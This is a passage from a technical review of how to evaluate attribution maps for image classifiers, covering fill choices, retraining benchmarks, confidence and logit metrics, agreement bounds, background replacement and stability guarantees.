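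However, among the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tested, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. A fill that keeps the image close to the training data may therefore leave much of the context in place.

Another remedy is to include masked images in training. Jain and colleagues trained ResNets on images with a random half of the patches missing, and these networks changed their predictions much less often when patches were removed. For transformers with dropped tokens, the extra training made little difference. EVAL-X, as described in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024), trains a separate network with each pixel masked at a 50% probability and uses it to score the explanations. The same network can score explanations from every attribution method.

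If a developer trains the deployed model this way from the start, the recursive test examines that model rather than one the tester trains afterwards, which may rely on different features. Random masks also look different from the masks that attribution maps produce, so a network that correctly classifies images with scattered gaps may still misclassify a single head on a large empty background.

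Lobet and Chiaromonte avoid this mismatch by training some PiNets on their own filtered images, with a penalty for any difference between the maps of the original and filtered images. These networks lost much less accuracy under filtering than ordinary PiNets. The gain may come from better maps, from training on filtered images, or from both.

### Retraining on the filtered data

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a benchmark called *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR). They compute an attribution map for every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They train five networks for each combination of attribution method and removal level, with levels from 10% to 90%. A larger drop in accuracy counts as evidence of a better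 attribution method. By this measure, the basic methods they tested were no better than a random ranking of the pixels, while two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better.

*Keep-and-retrain* reverses the procedure by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, replacing the rest and training a new network on the resulting images. A good map should now give high accuracy. Rong and colleagues call this version "least relevant first". Keep-and-retrain produces the same kind of image as a recursive test, but a new network makes the prediction.

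Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is not the one that the maps explain, and *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of the dataset's key features. In the earlier example, the model recognises cats by the litter box, and the map correctly marks the box. If ROAR removes the boxes, a new network can learn to recognise the cats themselves, so accuracy hardly drops and the faithful map gets a poor score. Keep-and-retrain can make the opposite mistake and give a good score to a map that marks only the cat, because a new network can learn from cats even if the original model ignored them.

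Hooker and colleagues' own synthetic example shows the same gap. Each input has 16 features that all contain a shared source of noise, but only four carry information about the label. The best linear model uses the other 12 to cancel the noise, even though they carry no information about the label on their own. When the researchers removed those 12 features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly. Retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed, because the remaining four were enough to cancel the noise. The researchers took this as evidence for retraining, reasoning that a ranking that puts uninformative features first should score badly, although the original model depends on those features.

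Song and colleagues criticise ROAR on the basis of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. It says that processing a signal, without going back to its source, cannot add information about that source. Let *Z* stand for the model together with the attribution method, *X* for the image and *A* for the map. If *k* is a fixed operation such as blurring, which uses only the map, then

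I(*Z*; *k*(*A*) | *X*) ≤ I(*Z*; *A* | *X*),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A blurred map therefore cannot contain more information about the model than the original map did.

They prove with a two-pixel example that a ROAR score can improve even when an operation destroys all this information. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. The map marks the pixel that *Z* selects, and *Z* selects each pixel half the time. After ROAR sets the marked pixel to 0, the best possible retrained classifier is right 75% of the time. If an operation replaces every map with one that marks the first pixel, ROAR always removes the label and accuracy falls to 50%. The score therefore improves, although the new map contains no information about *Z*.

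Blurring had a similar effect on real images. Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and max-pooling, which spreads each high score to its neighbours, improved it in 74. On ROAD, the benchmark that Rong and colleagues built on noisy linear imputation, Gaussian blurring improved the score in 78 comparisons and max-pooling in 76. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result close to Grad-CAM's.

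Some of these gains could be real despite the inequality, because blurring can remove random noise from a map and make its ranking of pixels more accurate without adding information. Comparing two masks that contain no information about the model is more conclusive. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neighbouring pixels can supply the information lost from scattered pixels, but not from the middle of a large hole. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level.

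Keep-and-retrain probably has the reverse bias. A scattered 10% of pixels still gives a rough view of the whole scene, which is how Hooker and colleagues' networks reached 63.53% accuracy, while a compact region of the same size may leave out most of the object.

### How far the fill changes rankings

The fill can decide which attribution method ranks first, even for a linear model. Picard and colleagues consider a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.2 and weights 1 and 3. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.9 and 0.6, so the first pixel matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 shifts the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second matters more. A zero fill favours methods that score a pixel by brightness times weight, and noise favours methods that score it by weight alone.

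The same researchers compared more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 using *Deletion*, which replaces the most important pixels step by step and tracks how fast the class score falls. The methods' ranking depended heavily on the fill, both for this network and for a vision transformer. *Insertion* is closer to a recursive test because it starts from the fill alone and adds the most important pixels. Its ranking was much more stable across 11 fills, though slightly less so for the transformer. But about 80% of the Insertion score came from off-distribution images, so the stability may show only that the same methods quickly bring the network back to familiar input whatever the fill.

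Rong and colleagues found that the fill also affects whether two versions of a test rank attribution methods similarly. One version removes the most important pixels first, and the other removes the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With noisy linear imputation, it was 0.61. Under the constant fill, one method ranked worst of four when the most important pixels were removed first and best when the least important were. Under the linear fill, it ranked best in both versions.

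A poor fill can make it impossible to tell a real explanation from a random one. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that scores regions of an image by switching them off in various combinations. They blacked out the highest-scoring regions and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its prediction. Random explanations changed the prediction about as often as LIME's did. They then repeated the experiment on a transformer, using LIME's explanations of that network and removing regions by dropping their tokens. This time, LIME clearly beat the random explanations.

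Researchers still use these benchmarks to evaluate new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method came first on ROAR with an average-colour fill and on ROAD with "a fixed imputer". If that phrase means a constant fill, this version of ROAD lacks the linear imputation that was meant to hide the mask. The method is also designed to produce less noisy maps, and smooth maps tend to score better on ROAR whether or not they are more faithful. The method also did well when the researchers compared its maps with outlines of the objects, a check that removes no pixels, but agreement with an outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

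## Measuring how the prediction changes

After running the model on the original and the filtered photograph, the tester must choose how to measure the difference between the two outputs. The usual measures can disagree about the same maps. In the made-up example below, a classifier with only two classes, "cat" and "dog", processes the original and filtered versions of four photographs. *Confidence* here is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the original photograph. With two classes, the prediction changes if this confidence falls below 0.5.

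| Photograph | True class | Original prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after | Relative drop | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | −1.79 |
| B | dog | cat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% | −1.25 |
| C | cat | cat | 0.90 | 0.99 | none | +2.40 |
| D | dog | dog | 0.99 | 0.66 | 33% | −3.93 |

The model is right about three of the four photographs before filtering and three after, so the recursive accuracy shift is zero. (Lobet and Chiaromonte describe a loss of accuracy as a positive shift, which reverses the sign of "after minus before".) But the model goes from right to wrong on A and from wrong to right on B. It repeats its prediction only for C and D, so the agreement rate is 50%.

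The accuracy shift scores maps by how much they help the model classify the filtered images correctly, while the agreement rate scores them by how often the model repeats its original answer, right or wrong. Agreement is the more direct measure of sufficiency, which concerns the answer the model gave. Neither measure takes the model's confidence into account.

### Changes in confidence

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced two confidence measures that are now conventional. Let *Yᵢ* be the model's confidence in a class on the full image *i*, *Oᵢ* its confidence in the same class on the filtered image, and *N* the number of images. Then

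Average Drop = (100/*N*) Σ max(0, *Yᵢ* − *Oᵢ*) / *Yᵢ*

Increase in Confidence = (100/*N*) × (number of images with *Oᵢ* > *Yᵢ*)

The original paper prints the first formula without dividing by *N*, although its text describes an average. The formula divides each fall in confidence by the original confidence, so falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.3 both count as 50% drops. The four photographs above have an Average Drop of 33% and an Increase in Confidence of 25%.

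Later papers keep this denominator but don't always mask the same part of the image. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, keeps the highlighted region, as a recursive test does, so a low Average Drop is good. *Multi-Head Explainer* (2025) prints the same formula but describes removing the highlighted region, and *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) darkens it, so for both a high value is good. Cai calls the removal version "Average Drop in Deletion" and reports both versions. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, the drop was 13.84% with the highlighted region kept and 43.82% with it removed. Comparing published values therefore requires checking which version each paper used.

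Average Drop depends on the size of each drop in confidence and ignores gains. Increase in Confidence only counts how often confidence rises, so a rise from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.99. The two measures can therefore rank methods differently. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Cai found that Grad-CAM++ had a slightly better Average Drop than Grad-CAM (22.44% against 22.67%) but a worse Increase in Confidence (26.65% against 29.99%). Chattopadhyay and colleagues had also found that the two measures ranked methods in opposite orders in one comparison.

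It is debatable whether a gain should count in a map's favour. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) interprets a gain as a sign that the map has removed unnecessary information. This makes sense if the goal is a cleaner image, but if the goal is to recover the model's output, a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is also a discrepancy, because something in the discarded context was lowering the confidence. In Cai's test of Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, confidence rose for 40% of the photographs. Averaging the absolute difference between *Yᵢ* and *Oᵢ* would count rises and falls equally.

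Average Drop also doesn't show whether the predicted class stays the same. In a problem with 1,000 classes, the top class's score can fall from 0.90 to 0.50 and still be the highest, or fall from 0.30 to 0.28 and end up below another class's score. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also points out that a map that marks every pixel gets a perfect Average Drop.

### Logits and rival classes

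A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, before it computes probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. When a probability is close to 1, a large change in the logits can barely change it.

With two classes, the difference between the logits is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the first class. The last column of the table shows how much this difference changed. For photograph D, it fell from 4.60 to 0.66. This was the largest change of the four, even though D had the smallest relative drop of the three photographs that lost confidence. The filter removed most of the model's margin for "dog" without changing the prediction. D's map therefore scores better than A's on Average Drop but worse on the change in logits.

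The two scales sometimes lead to the same conclusion. Ablation-CAM weights each of the network's grids by how much the class score falls when that grid is set to zero. In the supplement to the Ablation-CAM paper, Desai (2020) reports drops in both confidence and activation, the class's raw score. With the top 30% of pixels, Ablation-CAM had the smaller drop on both scales. Confidence fell by 38.85%, compared with 43.36% for Grad-CAM, and activation fell by 26.55%, compared with 32.34%.

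The logit of a single class can still mislead, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The "cat" logit could fall by 3 with no effect on the output if every other logit also fell by 3. Percentage drops are also unreliable because a logit can be zero or negative. A better measure is the margin between the original class and the highest-scoring other class. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a model can be compressed before its decisions change, defines the margin as the log-probability of the original top option minus that of the best other option. In a recursive test, the margin on the filtered image is negative exactly when the prediction has changed, and its size shows how close the result was.

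*Finer-CAM* (2025) also accounts for the rival class, for images in which similar classes share most of their features. Its *relative confidence drop* is the fall in the target class's confidence minus the fall in the most similar class's confidence. Suppose the target falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If the similar class rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the relative drop is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. If the similar class stays at 0.2 and the lost probability goes to unrelated classes, the relative drop is only 0.2. *Finer-CAM* removes the highlighted pixels, so a large value is good. In a recursive test, which keeps them, a large value would mean that the map had left out what separates the two classes.

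### Insertion curves

All these measures compare the original image with one filtered version, whereas insertion uses a series of versions made by adding pixels to the fill in order of importance. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence in the original class at each step. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) credit the method to Petsiuk and colleagues. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, they use insertion and its reverse, deletion, to check that their recogniser relies on the signing hand.

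Suppose the model's confidence on the full image is 0.8, and the tester restores a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one map, confidence goes 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, and the area under the confidence curve is 0.70. With another, it goes 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, and the area is about 0.53. A recursive test that keeps half of the pixels would show little difference between these maps (0.8 against 0.7), but a test that keeps a quarter would show a large difference (0.8 against 0.2). With the area, the tester doesn't have to choose a single threshold, and maps that put the most useful pixels first score higher.

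But the curve uses only the order of the pixels, so a map with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same curve as one with scores of 0.51 and 0.50. *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (2022) therefore includes a variant that correlates the importance scores with the changes in confidence as a blurred image gradually becomes clear. The area also grows when confidence rises above its original level. If confidence reaches 0.99 on a quarter of the image and then falls to 0.60 on the whole image, the map scores very well, although the partial image does not reproduce the original output.

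Some researchers plot accuracy instead of confidence, which brings the true labels back into the test. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) restored pixels in steps of 5% of the image, up to 45%, and measured accuracy over 5,000 small photographs. They also found that methods that did well on insertion tended to do badly on deletion, and took this as a sign that the two tests measure different things. We would expect this when evidence is redundant, as with the cat's head and body.

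### Flips that cancel

Accuracy can stay the same even when many predictions change, because the model can correct old mistakes while making new ones. Researchers face the same problem when they compress a language model and check whether its answers stay the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less, but could change 5% or more of the answers, and as many as 13.6% under some methods.

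*Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) is closer to a recursive test because it shortens the input and leaves the model unchanged. Language models answered questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with either the full supporting text or a compressed version. Compression turned wrong answers into right ones in 19.1% of all cases. Of the answers that were right with the full text, 35.7% became wrong. These percentages have different bases, so subtracting them doesn't give the net change in accuracy. If the models had been right 53.5% of the time with the full text, the gains and losses would have cancelled, and accuracy would have stayed the same even though 38% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

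Simple counting shows how much an accuracy shift can hide. The derivation that follows is original and does not come from the studies cited. Let *a* be accuracy before filtering, *r* accuracy after filtering, and *c* the share of inputs that the model gets right both times. The share it gets wrong both times is then 1 − *a* − *r* + *c*. With only two classes, two wrong answers to the same input must be the same answer, so

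agreement = *c* + (1 − *a* − *r* + *c*) = 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*c*.

The share *c* cannot be larger than either *a* or *r*, and it cannot be smaller than 0 or *a* + *r* − 1. Therefore

|*a* + *r* − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *r*|.

If accuracy is 90% before and after, agreement between the two sets of predictions can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. In a test of 1,000 images, up to 200 predictions may have changed, 100 from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. If accuracy is 99% before and after, at most 20 can have changed. Unchanged accuracy is therefore much stronger evidence of unchanged predictions when the model is very accurate. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives a lower bound on how often two decision makers are both right or both wrong, which is also 80% in the first case.

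With more than two classes, a model can give two different wrong answers for the same input, so the lower bound weakens to max(0, *a* + *r* − 1). The two bounds differ only when the accuracies add up to less than 1. At 40% accuracy before and 30% after, a two-class model must give the same answer both times on at least 30% of the inputs, while a model with many classes might do so on none. Even when accuracy is higher, changes from one wrong class to another don't affect it. A classifier that gets the same 76% of photographs right both times could still change its answer on all of the other 24%.

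### Right and wrong predictions

High agreement isn't conclusive either, because accurate predictions often coincide. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make their errors independently. They are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of the items (0.95² + 0.05²). Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

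where "expected" is the agreement that independent errors would produce. With two classes and 90% accuracy before and after filtering, expected agreement is 82%. Observed agreement of 82% therefore gives κ = 0, while 96% gives κ = 0.78.

The model's mistakes are particularly informative. An accurate model may predict "cat" for any filtered image that clearly shows a cat, possibly by using features it didn't use the first time. A filtered image that reproduces an unusual mistake is more likely to contain whatever caused the original prediction.

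Cai describes a ResNet-18 that labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead", with a map that highlighted the shark's tail. If the network again predicts "hammerhead" from the tail alone, the map has recovered the prediction and accuracy doesn't change. If the network now predicts "tiger shark", accuracy rises even though the map has failed to recover the prediction. A rise in accuracy therefore shows that the map failed to reproduce some predictions, just as a fall does. Cai likewise uses the predicted class to calculate confidence measures, because using the true class would mix the model's accuracy into the explanation's score.

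### Class balance and the problem of absence

The accuracy shift also depends on how many images of each class are in the test set. Suppose a detector decides whether an image contains a triangle, as in Lobet and Chiaromonte's ToyShapes experiment, and is always right on full images. Suppose also that its attribution maps are useless because they are all blank, which makes every filtered image black. If the detector answers "absent" for a black image, it is wrong only about the images that contain a triangle, so its accuracy falls by the fraction of test images that contain one.

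| Share of images with a triangle | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy shift | Agreement, "present" | Agreement, "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 30% | −70 points | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% | −30 points | 0% | 100% |

The maps and the detector are equally bad and equally good in both rows, but the accuracy shift more than doubles. This example is a calculation and not a published result, though the assumption about black images is realistic. A PiNet of the default kind calculates its logit as

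*â* + *b̂*² Σ (coefficient × pixel brightness),

where *â* and *b̂* are fixed numbers in the trained network, and answers "present" if the result is above zero. The coefficients lie between 0 and 1, so if brightness is never negative, the sum cannot be negative either. A network that ever answers "absent" must therefore have an *â* of zero or less. On a black image the sum is zero, which leaves only *â*, so the answer is always "absent".

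Lobet and Chiaromonte partly allow for this by plotting the accuracy of always answering "present", the more common class in their data. They treat recursive accuracy below that line as a sign of gross insufficiency. This comparison detects blank maps but can miss less extreme failures. If 70% of images contain triangles and filtering changes the prediction to "absent" for 30% of those, accuracy falls from 100% to 79%, which is still above the 70% line.

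It isn't clear what a good map would look like for an image without triangles, because nothing in the image is evidence for "absent" in the way that a triangle is evidence for "present". Lobet and Chiaromonte's ground-truth maps mark triangles, so the correct map for such an image is empty, and the share of triangle pixels that a map finds is undefined (zero divided by zero). An empty map passes the recursive test trivially because the fill alone belongs to the class "absent". A map that marks a circle or a few random background pixels is also likely to pass.

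Under the strict definition of sufficiency, the empty map fails because some of its completions contain a triangle. Any of the four quadrants in a ToyShapes image may contain one, so a strict sufficient reason has to fix enough pixels in every quadrant to rule out a triangle. The same conflict arises when a model finds no tumour in a scan. An empty map shows that the model found nothing, while a map of the whole organ shows where a tumour would have changed the answer. Both are reasonable explanations, and both pass when the unmarked area is filled with black. Filling it with pieces of images that contain triangles or tumours would distinguish them.

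A fill can bias the prediction towards one class even when no class means "absent". In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on four sets of time series, such as sensor readings, using two types of network. They replaced points from most to least important, then repeated the test in the reverse order, and measured the difference in how quickly confidence fell. This difference often varied by class, and the fills that worked best overall often produced the largest gaps between classes. They attribute this to networks learning to associate particular fill values, such as zero, with particular classes.

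They propose subtracting a penalty from the average score. In their example, one class scores a perfect 1 and the other 0, so the average is 0.5. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their scores, also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. This prevents a good average from hiding a class on which the test failed, but the adjusted score doesn't show which class that is, whereas reporting both scores does.

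### Reporting agreement by class

A more informative report groups the images by the model's original prediction and gives the agreement rate for each group. In the triangle example, agreement is 0% for "present" and 100% for "absent", whatever the class balance. Within each group, the tester should separate predictions that were originally right from those that were wrong, and report rises and falls in confidence separately. The margin between the top two classes helps distinguish a narrow flip from a complete change of answer.

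Measuring changes in confidence can't replace counting how often the top choice flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) proves that the distance between two sets of probabilities limits how often the top choice can change, but this limit allows several times more flips than compression causes. Counting flips requires no extra model runs, since the model has already made both predictions.

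Splitting the results by class leaves fewer images in each group, so error margins should accompany the counts. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports raw counts with Wilson intervals, which remain reliable when flips are rare. If 40 of 1,000 predictions flip, the flip rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 3.0% to 5.4%. If 2 of 50 flip, the rate is the same, but the interval is 1.1% to 13.5%.

The accuracy shift is still useful in some cases. A large fall shows that many predictions changed, since a fall of 30 points means that at least 30% of them did. The shift also gives a more precise estimate of agreement when the original accuracy is higher. If accuracy falls or stays the same, and the two accuracies add up to at least 1, the possible range of agreement is 2(1 − *a*) wide. Lobet and Chiaromonte kept only models with at least 98% accuracy on validation data, so if accuracy on the test images was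 similar, the range was about four points wide. Cancelling flips were therefore a minor concern in their experiment, and class balance was a larger one. Accuracy is also the right measure for other purposes, such as deciding whether a system can store only the highlighted regions and still classify its images correctly.

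## Testing whether the explanation depends on context

The direct test of robustness to context compares the original map with the recursive explanation, the map computed afresh on the filtered image.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, made this comparison five years before the PiNets paper. Their *Coherency* score is the Pearson correlation *r* between the two maps, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to a percentage:

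Coherency = 100% × (1 + *r*)/2.

Suppose the original map gives four pixels the scores (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0). If the map of the filtered image is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), Coherency is 100%, because halving every score doesn't change the correlation. The penalty that Lobet and Chiaromonte used to train some PiNets on their own filtered images would count this change, because it measures the raw difference between the maps. If the new map is instead (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0), Coherency is still 78%, even though the top pixel has lost most of its score. Unrelated maps score about 50%, so a score of 70% means much weaker agreement than it would on a scale where unrelated maps score 0%. If either map is blank, the correlation is undefined.

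Poppi and colleagues computed both maps for the same class, regardless of which class the model predicted for the filtered image. They report results on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Score-CAM masks the image with each of the network's grids and weights that grid by the model's confidence on the masked image.

| Method | Coherency, VGG-16 | Average map score, VGG-16 | Coherency, ResNet-50 | Average map score, ResNet-50 |
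|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 15.7% | 82.8% | 22.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 89.3% | 26.3% | 97.8% | 44.0% |
| Score-CAM | 93.8% | 20.3% | 98.1% | 42.1% |

On ResNet-50, the two methods with nearly perfect Coherency also kept about twice as much of the image as Grad-CAM. Keeping more of the image makes high Coherency easier to achieve, because less context is removed. Map size can't fully explain the scores, since Score-CAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 with smaller maps, but it is still a reason to read Coherency alongside map size. Poppi and colleagues combine the two in a composite score, which the next section discusses.

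A deeper limit of coherency is that it removes context only to the extent that the map gave it a low score. If a map gives the cat a score of 1 and the litter box 0.3, the filtered photograph still contains a dim litter box, and the attribution method may still respond to it. The test also never substitutes a different context. A map might stay the same when the litter box is blacked out but change when a dog's bowl replaces it. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe robustness in terms of removing or replacing the litter box, but their experiment only removes context, and they leave a thorough test to future work.

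### Replacing the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) had already built the materials for such a test in *Noise or Signal*, to study the models themselves. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images each. One version of the test set takes each new background from an image of the same class, and another takes it from an image of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second, which they call the BG-gap, measures the effect of a misleading background.

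The same-class version controls for the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting itself. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random one. Accuracy was 19.9 points lower with random backgrounds than on the originals, but 13.9 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the right class. The BG-gap is the remaining 6.0 points. Across networks, the BG-gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes.

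Some backgrounds do far more harm than the average one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. So even the complete object is rarely sufficient in the strict sense, although it usually is in the probabilistic sense. They also estimate that the network needed the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it classified the full image correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. That figure is probably too high, because the pasting itself will have caused some of those failures.

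Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between same-class and random backgrounds with a continuous scale. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise them, then pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds at varying distances. Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar pairings, so choosing related backgrounds makes the test milder. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes of human environments, showed the opposite trend.

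Bersch and colleagues also tested whole objects on plain black, white and noise backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, but differed little between these backgrounds. The small difference is reassuring about black fills, but it may not hold for the fragments of objects that attribution maps often keep.

A background's texture can make it difficult, as can class distance. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a seal detector tested on 44 images, each placed in 15 environments. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 composites, with almost no misses in cities and offices. Beaches, rocks and snow accounted for 29 of the misses; they are plausible places for a seal, but their textures sometimes obscured the animal. Many environments also produced false detections, such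 as clouds labelled as seals. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, avoids one source of confusion by using only natural backgrounds with no detectable objects.

To test the explanation by replacing backgrounds, the tester has to recompute the map for each composite and compare scores only on the pixels that did not change, because high scores on the new background may be correct. Comparing same-class with random backgrounds would again help separate the effect of context from the effect of pasting.

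The result also depends on how the test defines context. Xiao and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds with annotated boxes and a segmentation algorithm, whereas a recursive test treats everything the map leaves unmarked as context. For the model that recognises cats by the litter box, a faithful map marks the litter box, which a recursive test then keeps. Replacing everything outside the cat's outline removes the litter box, so the prediction and the map may both change. Such a change exposes a weakness in the model, even though the original map was correct. A tester who wants to examine the map should therefore keep the regions it marks and replace the rest of the image.

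### Pasting in something that shouldn't matter

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested attribution methods more directly by adding objects to images that were no help in the model's task. They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing, so the presence of a dog did not help predict whether the scene was a bedroom or a bamboo forest. A ResNet-50 trained to classify the scenes was 94.0% accurate with the objects present and 95.5% without them.

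A method that gives the dog a higher score than the piece of forest it covers is therefore probably wrong. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient made the fewest such errors. The plain gradient scores each pixel by how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. But it did poorly when Yang and Kim tested whether methods were sensitive to the difference between two models. They measured how much more importance each method gave the objects in a network trained to name objects than in the scene network.

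Yang and Kim's other test is closer to measuring robustness to context. They used an optimiser to create a dog-like patch that barely changes the model's raw class scores when added to a scene. In one example the scores changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. An attribution method passes on an image if its average attribution score for the patch's region changes by less than 10% when the patch is added. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the region much higher attribution scores in over 80% of images.

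A model can use a patch that leaves its output unchanged, so some of the attributions that Yang and Kim count as false positives may be accurate. For example, if a linear model gives two pixels weights of 1 and −1, raising the brightness of both by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged because the effects cancel. A method that scores each pixel by brightness times weight would raise one score by 0.5 and lower the other by 0.5, which accurately describes the calculation. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores, so the region's average would typically rise and the method could fail their test. The plain gradient would pass, but only because a linear model's gradient is the same for every input.

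### Adding the context back piece by piece

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) calls an explanation *stable* if the model's prediction stays the same whichever parts of the removed context are restored to the filtered image. In one of the paper's examples, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the top-ranked quarter of the patches, but restoring one more patch changed its prediction to "axolotl".

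The earlier Boolean model, x1 AND (NOT x2 OR x3), fails in the same way on the input (1, 1, 1). x1 passes the recursive test when the other features are set to zero, but restoring x2 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0.

An image has too many combinations of patches to check them all. If a map keeps 16 of 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) ways to restore some of the other 48. Xue and colleagues therefore define two weaker properties. An explanation is *incrementally stable* with radius *r* if restoring any *r* or fewer patches to the filtered image doesn't change the prediction. It is *decrementally stable* with radius *r* if the model makes the same prediction on the full image as on the filtered one, and removing any *r* or fewer unmarked patches from the full image doesn't change that prediction.

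To guarantee a radius, they change the model. *Multiplicative smoothing* makes many copies of the input, keeps each patch in a copy with probability λ, and averages the model's class probabilities over the copies. A given patch can affect only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total, and it can change a probability in each copy by at most 1. Restoring one patch can therefore lower the leading class by at most λ and raise the runner-up by at most λ. If their averaged probabilities on the filtered image are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the prediction is safe up to

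radius = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/(2λ).

With probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 and λ = 1/8, the radius is 0.50/0.25 = 2 patches. The decremental radius uses the probabilities on the full image and tends to be larger, because the model is more confident when more of the image is present. The method draws its random masks from a set of 64, so 64 runs of the model give the exact average.

These guarantees are small because, even at full confidence, the smoothed model's radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is 4 of the 64 patches when λ = 1/8. A smaller λ raises this limit but removes more of every copy, which lowers accuracy, especially for ResNet-50. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, not an ordinary deployed classifier. When Xue and colleagues searched for patches that would change the prediction, they could often add back up to half the image without changing it. The formula therefore probably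 greatly underestimates how robust the explanations are, although the search may have missed patches that would change the prediction.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that every addition preserve the prediction. Its *stability rate* at radius *r* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a random set of up to *r* unmarked features is restored. In the Boolean example, a radius of 1 allows three possibilities: restoring nothing, x2 or x3. Two of these preserve the prediction, so the rate is 2/3. A radius of 2 also allows restoring both features, which preserves the prediction too, so the rate rises to 3/4.

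The tester can estimate this rate by sampling, which works with any model and needs no smoothing. Trying ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random additions is enough to get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this takes 738 runs. If the tester only wants to show that failures are rare, 59 random additions can be enough. If all 59 preserve the prediction, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions would change it. Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard" stability, but a few additions may still change the prediction.

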